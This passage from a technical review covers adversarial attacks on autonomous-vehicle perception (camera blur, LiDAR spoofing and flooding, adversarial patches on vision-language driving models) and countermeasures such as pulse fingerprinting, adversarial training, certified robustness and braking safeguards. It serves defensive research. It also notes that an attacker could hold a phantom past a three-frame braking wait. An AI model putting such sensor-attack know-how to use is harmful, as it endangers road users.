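Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route, even though its LiDAR data was intact. Because the penalties multiply, a score of 0.13 does not mean the vehicle was hundreds of times more dangerous than with a score of 36, which corresponds to two collisions.

A vehicle can also score near zero because it hardly moved. Under continuous strong interference, Transfuser covered 0.26% of the route, about 3 m, and committed no violations.

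All these results come from one 1,130 m route with dense traffic, and each score appears to come from a single run. CARLA involves some randomness, and a small change in steering can alter the traffic that the vehicle meets later. This probably explains why Transfuser had a perfect score with interference in every 4th frame but only 22 with interference in every 11th. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine interference runs, counting the weaker versions, but 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

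The blur results are more convincing, because both models did worse the more often the blur occurred. Under the other two attacks, Interfuser's performance generally dropped less than Transfuser's. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's safety controller, which limits the model's actions using a predicted map of nearby objects. If they are right, some explicit representation of objects is useful even in an end-to-end model.

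Such models can also fail without any attack on their sensor data. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD, two commonly tested end-to-end models, did well in ordinary simulated traffic but much worse when the surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

*UniAda* (2026) attacked three other end-to-end models with a single faint pattern that works on any image and disturbs steering and speed together. The pattern increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the strongest earlier method did. An error of this size can take a vehicle out of its lane if it lasts, but the model may correct it on the next image, so steering error alone is not enough to estimate a crash rate.

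### Vision-language driving models

Some recent driving models build on large language models and can describe the scene or explain a decision. Researchers call them vision-language-action models if they also output the driving action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) notes that a patch in the camera's view can distort both the visual data and such a model's understanding of the scene, leading to an unsafe action.

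These models often fail even without an attack. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, SimLingo had a driving score of 85 and a success rate of 67%, among the best results listed in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Counting every failed run under attack as a success for the attacker would therefore exaggerate the attack's effect.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) corrects for this in its closed-loop tests of vision-language-action models that reason before acting. It subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack, and counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold over several consecutive steps. A deviation is not necessarily a collision, so its success rates are not comparable with the violation rates in the stop-sign tests.

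There is less evidence on natural corruptions. The RoboDriveVLM benchmark tested how six sensor corruptions affect the trajectories that vision-language models predict on nuScenes recordings. *Lost in Fog* (2026) points out that earlier tests like this do not show how fog or a degraded sensor changes a model's reasoning, or how that change affects its driving.

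## What can stop the error at each stage, and at what cost

Unlike fog, an attacker can study an improved detector and redesign the attack to defeat it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points to several defences for camera-LiDAR fusion that were later defeated by adaptive attacks. A defence tested only against older attacks may therefore protect a vehicle much less than its success rate suggests.

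### Rejecting false laser pulses

Random pulse timing stops an attacker from placing false points precisely. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents an attack on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, recommends LiDARs with random timing as a countermeasure because the attack relies on a known scan pattern. Flooding doesn't require precise placement, so some LiDARs also fingerprint their pulses by sending two pulses a random interval apart and accepting only pairs of echoes with the same interval.

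When many false pulses arrive, two of them can be the right interval apart by chance. Suppose the receiver listens for one microsecond, long enough for an echo from 150 m, and accepts intervals up to 10 nanoseconds too short or too long. If false pulses arrive at random every 100 nanoseconds on average, each of the ten or so pulses has about a 20% chance of a partner at the right interval, so the receiver finds about two false pairs per measurement.

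Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, make the relative strength of the two pulses random as well. Their design accepts a pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and strength ratio that the LiDAR sent, Δt′ and r′ are the measured ones, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio of a real echo stays the same. If one false pair in ten has the right ratio by chance, the two false pairs in the example fall to 0.2 per measurement.

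The team flooded a prototype aimed at a pedestrian 40 m away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint, but 73% were correct with it. That would probably be enough to detect the pedestrian, because the attackers in the 2025 road tests apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

The prototype applied the check only after scanning, to two recordings of the scene made at different laser strengths. Nonaka and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the scheme but cannot predict the random values, though they tested only ordinary flooding. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would also copy the fingerprint, and they acknowledge that this attack requires another defence.

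The check needs little power. The receiver circuit uses 3.1 milliwatts per channel, less than half as much as any of the comparable chips the paper lists. The prototype detected bright targets up to 120 m away but dark ones only up to 50 m, a limit the paper attributes to the optics. LiDARs that measure a frequency shift instead of timing pulses are naturally less sensitive to light from other sources, but they are expensive.

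Flooding is much harder to undo after the LiDAR has produced its point cloud. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* explains that the false points are then statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Its method instead reconstructs the scene from the full light signal, which contains information that the LiDAR discards when it reduces the signal to points.

### Training the detector on attacks

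Adversarial training adds attacks to the detector's training data, with the correct boxes as the answers. In its standard form, developers look for network weights θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(P + δ), G) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point i

P is a point cloud, G is the set of its correct boxes, δ is the set of shifts applied to the points, and E is the average over the training scenes. The inner maximisation is the same search for harmful shifts that Gkillas and colleagues use to test detectors. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to reduce the loss under those shifts.

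Adversarial training is slow because it searches for an attack at each training step. If the search takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The detector's robustness also depends on how well the search finds strong attacks. With small voxels, gradients often point in poor directions, so the detector may learn to resist only weak attacks.

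Adversarial training works best against the attack used in training, as it did with the car camouflage designed by Lyu and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested it against a different attack. They replaced 10% of BEVDet's training data with images whose pixels they had altered adversarially, and trained the detector for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy still fell substantially when they inserted the adversarial cylinder they had designed for the original BEVDet, without adapting it to the retrained one.

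The retrained BEVDet had an mAP of 28.4 on clean images, compared with 30.9 for the original in the main tests. If the two test sets match, retraining reduced accuracy on clean images by about 8%.

*APC* (2026), a study of networks that classify single objects from their points, describes such a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as general. But its method, which repairs the points before classification, improved accuracy on clean data from one of its datasets, so a loss on clean data is common but not inevitable. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training of future LiDAR detectors, but these detectors would need testing both on clean data and against attacks not used in training.

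### Training on noise and damaged data

Developers can also train a detector on noise, fog or missing data, without searching for the worst case, so that it learns how much to rely on each input. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested a camera-based detector that also receives lists of objects from other vehicles. When the lists contained large errors in position and angle, a detector trained only on perfect lists scored 0.02 on the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. It had learned to rely on the lists so heavily that they overrode its camera data. Versions trained with noisy lists stayed close to or above the camera-only score in most settings.

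*Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (Chung, An and colleagues, 2026) reports better accuracy on both clean and corrupted images without additional data. The method makes several copies of a camera detector, deletes different connections at random from each, retrains the copies and averages their weights. The final network is no slower than the original, so the extra computation is in training.

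A common way of adding training data may make detectors more vulnerable. Developers often copy the LiDAR points of a labelled car into other training scenes, so that the detector trains on more cars. The copied points can be ones that a real scan could not produce, such as points behind a wall. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) suspect in *ATLAS* that this teaches detectors to accept the phantom cars that an attacker creates with false laser returns.

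Tests of nine detectors on Waymo recordings, with simulated attacks lasting 32 frames, showed that detectors with higher clean accuracy generally missed fewer objects when points were removed but reported more phantom objects when points were added. In the hardest test with stationary phantoms, CenterPoint reported 32% of them, while MSF-8f, a more accurate detector that combines eight frames, reported 54%. When the attack removed 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector, CenterPoint missed the target in 77% of cases and MSF-8f in 54%. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so raising the confidence threshold enough to remove them would also discard many real objects.

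Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a memory of earlier scans to one detector, but it still detected phantoms as real objects. This is indirect evidence that the problem lies in training. Retraining the same detector without copied cars would test this more directly.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter a particular result. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker who stays within that limit, but it is hard to prove for a network as large as a detector.

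Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic methods for bounding a network's output can need more than 5,000 GB of memory for YOLO, a widely used family of 2D detectors. The detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore used a much smaller network and images of 52 × 52 pixels. A normal YOLO image is 640 × 640, which is about 150 times as many pixels.

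Guarantees are easier to obtain for a network that only classifies a single object. One approach divides the object's points into groups, classifies each group separately and chooses the class with the most votes. If each changed point can affect at most two groups, 50 changed points can affect at most 100. Each switched vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so these changes cannot overturn a lead of more than 200 votes. *PointCert* (2023), which uses voting, guarantees the correct class for 79% of test objects when an attacker changes up to 50 points in any way.

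Voting cannot protect against slight shifts of all the points, because such shifts affect every group. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) provides guarantees against them, but again only for classifying single objects. A driving scene contains many objects, and the detector also has to locate them.

Huang and colleagues certified four 3D detectors against changes in the position of the car ahead. They used randomised smoothing, which runs a detector on many copies of the data with random noise added and takes the median result. A small change in the data can shift the distribution of these results only by a limited amount. The guaranteed percentile is

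q_low = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and q is 0.5 for the median. M_x and M_p are the largest changes in the image and the point cloud between any possible position of the car and the nearest tested one, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels. If the square root equals 1, q_low is 0.16. The median confidence for an untested position then cannot fall below the lowest 16th percentile found at the tested ones.

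The team created 62 simulated scenes for each type of movement. They turned the car up to 30 degrees either way, or placed it anywhere from 10 to 15 m ahead. The table gives the percentage of scenes where confidence is guaranteed to be at least 0.8, then the percentage where IoU is guaranteed to be at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Car turns up to 30° | Car 10 to 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
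| MonoCon | Camera | 76 / 0 | 27 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 50 / 53 | 61 / 48 |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

FocalsConv was guaranteed to detect the turning car in every scene, but an accurate box position was not guaranteed in any of them. Only CLOCs had guarantees for both confidence and position.

Smoothing can also make a detector worse. When the car turned by up to 20 degrees, the original CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene, even at the worst angle found. The smoothed version did so in only half of the scenes. At 30 degrees, however, smoothing raised the share of such scenes from 3% to 50%.

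Smoothing requires the vehicle to run the detector on many noisy copies of each frame. With 100 copies and ten frames per second, that is 1,000 runs per second, though Huang and colleagues call the method efficient enough for use on the road. Their test images were only 64 × 87 pixels, and the guarantees hold with 95% statistical confidence. The guarantees cover an ordinary car that turns or changes distance, but not printed patches or false laser returns.

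Liu, Chi and colleagues certify complete YOLO detectors, including the removal of duplicate boxes, by accepting a weaker guarantee. They show with confidence 1 − β that at least a share 1 − α of random changes within a limit leave the object detected. The first step needs at least

N = 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

random samples. To cover 99% of changes with 99.9% confidence, N is about 2,440. This is useful against sensor noise, but an attacker does not choose changes at random, and all the harmful ones could be in the remaining 1%.

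### Checking whether an object is physically plausible

A real car blocks laser beams, so if many beams pass through a reported car and hit the road behind it, the car is probably a phantom. In 2020, Sun and colleagues proposed a check based on this principle, CARLO (described in Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari), together with an attack that used up to 200 false points. They reported that CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. Newer equipment can add thousands of false points, which could replace most of the echoes from behind the phantom and leave the check with little evidence.

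Other checks test for the empty shadow that a solid object leaves in the point cloud. A mirror sheet like the one in the Shadow Hack attack produces such a gap, so the phantom object it creates might pass. Software can also compare the spacing of the points with the known spacing of the laser beams, but an attacker who copies the scan pattern closely enough would reproduce that spacing.

A simpler filter removes points that are unusually far from their neighbours, which helps with scattered snowflakes and stray laser returns. But a distant pedestrian returns few points, so a strict filter may remove some of them too. Like the other plausibility checks, this filter cannot restore a car whose points are missing.

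### Using earlier frames to repair the present one

Earlier frames can fill gaps if the software does not mix them with damaged data too readily. Zhang, Panse and colleagues gave a LiDAR detector a memory, which predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects and compares this with the new scan. It reduced missed targets slightly, from 86.8% to 82.3% in the test with a 60-degree sector. When points were added to the scan, the memory increased phantoms in five of six settings, by up to six percentage points. Accuracy on clean data rose from 49.0 to 54.3, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the weaker protection against phantoms.

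Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, use a similar idea for cameras. A network predicts the current bird's-eye-view map from the previous one and the ego vehicle's movement. A second network adds information from the damaged current images:

f_rec = f_pred + α × A(f_pred, f_corrupt)

Here f_pred is the predicted map, f_corrupt is the map from the current images, and A selects the parts of the current map that fit the prediction. The learned factor α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the selected information the software adds.

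In a test with noisy images, predicting vehicle areas from earlier frames alone worked better than combining the noisy images with earlier frames. It scored 30.1 for overlap between the predicted and real areas, compared with 20.2 and 22.3 for two common ways of combining frames and 15.5 for a single frame.

A repair that relies on predictions from earlier frames cannot work for long, because those frames do not contain a child who has just run into the road. Zhuo and colleagues therefore add current data back. An attacker who knows about the repair could also start the attack gradually, so that the prediction already contains the error.

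### Detecting an attack without identifying objects

Sahu and colleagues developed AD², a small network that raises an alarm instead of repairing the data. It compares overlapping images from three cameras with each other and with the previous set, then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks they used against Transfuser and Interfuser.

AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. Each decision took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for the best earlier method, which was 98.1% accurate. The test used a different simulated route from the training data but the same three types of attack. Methods that flag unusual images without learning specific attacks recognised the blur attack but could not separate the other two from normal images. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that AD² would recognise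 a new attack.

Even with no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. A vehicle that stopped at each one would be unusable, so it would have to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping.

Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about AD². They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. This argument is plausible for the blur and the interference, but less so for the phantom patterns, which the researchers added to the images digitally.

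### Making the controller less sensitive to errors

The controller can allow for unreliable detections even when their cause is unknown. Ganiuly and colleagues added three safeguards to their simulated vehicle and repeated the scenarios with the same injected errors.

| Safeguard | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking only after three consecutive frames with the obstacle | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops | Later braking for real obstacles (not measured) |
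| Limit on how fast the braking command can change | Repeated braking and accelerating stopped in 78.5% of affected runs, and average jerk fell by 41.2% | Slower full braking in a real emergency (not measured) |
| Lower speed when detections become unstable | Highway collisions after missed detections fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs | 6.8% longer travel time |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. With all three safeguards, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency stops by 54.1%. These exact percentages are doubtful too, because the paper's results with normal perception contradict each other. The simulated errors also did not adapt to the safeguards. An attacker who knows that the vehicle waits three frames only has to maintain a phantom for a fourth, and the laser-made wall in the earlier road tests lasted as long as the attack.

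When the obstacle is real, waiting before braking leaves less distance in which to stop. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 6 m during a 0.3-second wait. If it brakes at 6 m/s² for a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead, it stops in time without the wait but hits the obstacle at 26 km/h with it. Uber's vehicle in Tempe travelled about 20 m during its one-second pause, at a similar speed.

The wait can be much longer if the detection flickers. For a detector that finds an object with probability p in each frame, independently, the average number of frames before n consecutive detections is

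(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) pⁿ)

If a tracker confirms an object only after three consecutive detections, and each frame has an independent 90% chance of detecting it, confirmation takes 3.7 frames on average. If fog or darkness lowers that chance to 50%, the average rises to 14 frames. At ten frames per second, this is 1.4 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 28 m. Requiring three detections out of five frames instead shortens the delay but confirms more phantom objects.

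One compromise is to brake gently at the first detection and fully once the object is confirmed. Braking at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds lowers the speed from 20 to 19.4 m/s, a loss of only 2 km/h if the obstacle turns out to be a phantom. If it is real, the impact speed in the example falls from 26 to 19 km/h. The wait for confirmation can also depend on distance, because a possible obstacle 100 m away leaves time for several more frames.

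Limiting how fast the braking command can change also lengthens the stopping distance. If deceleration builds up evenly to 6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, the vehicle needs about 6 m more to stop from 20 m/s than if it braked at the full rate immediately. The limit should therefore be looser when the evidence for an obstacle is strong.

Slowing down is the only one of the three safeguards that helps directly when an object is missing from the data. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 20 to 15 m/s shortens it from 33 to 19 m. But the vehicle must first detect that its perception is unstable, and perception that misses the same car in every frame gives stable results.

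### When the vehicle should stop, and when stopping is dangerous

If its sensors become too unreliable for it to keep driving, a driverless vehicle has to bring itself to a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. It may slow down, leave the road at the next exit, pull over or stop in its lane. Sahu and colleagues suggest responding to AD²'s alarm with a safe stop, but leave this to future work.

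Before pulling over, the vehicle must confirm that the hard shoulder is empty. If dirt or an attack has disabled the sensors it would use for this, it needs a backup that the same fault does not affect. Stopping in the lane requires less information but creates an obstacle for everyone behind, which is especially dangerous on a motorway, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing.

Suppose fog limits visibility to 100 m and another driver is following at 30 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the driver needs

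30 × 1 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 105 m

to stop, so a car standing in the lane becomes visible too late. If the automated vehicle instead continues at 15 m/s, the driver only has to lose 15 m/s of closing speed, which takes 34 m. The automated vehicle needs the same 34 m to stop for an obstacle of its own, assuming the same reaction time. As long as its sensors still work reliably to at least that distance, driving slowly to an exit is safer in this example than stopping at once.

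If the vehicle stops whenever the alarm goes off, an attacker can also block a road with any disturbance that triggers the alarm, without having to create a convincing phantom object. Ignoring the alarm could be worse, so the response has to depend on how much reliable information remains and where the vehicle is.

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can cause harm. A human-driven car had struck the woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 m.
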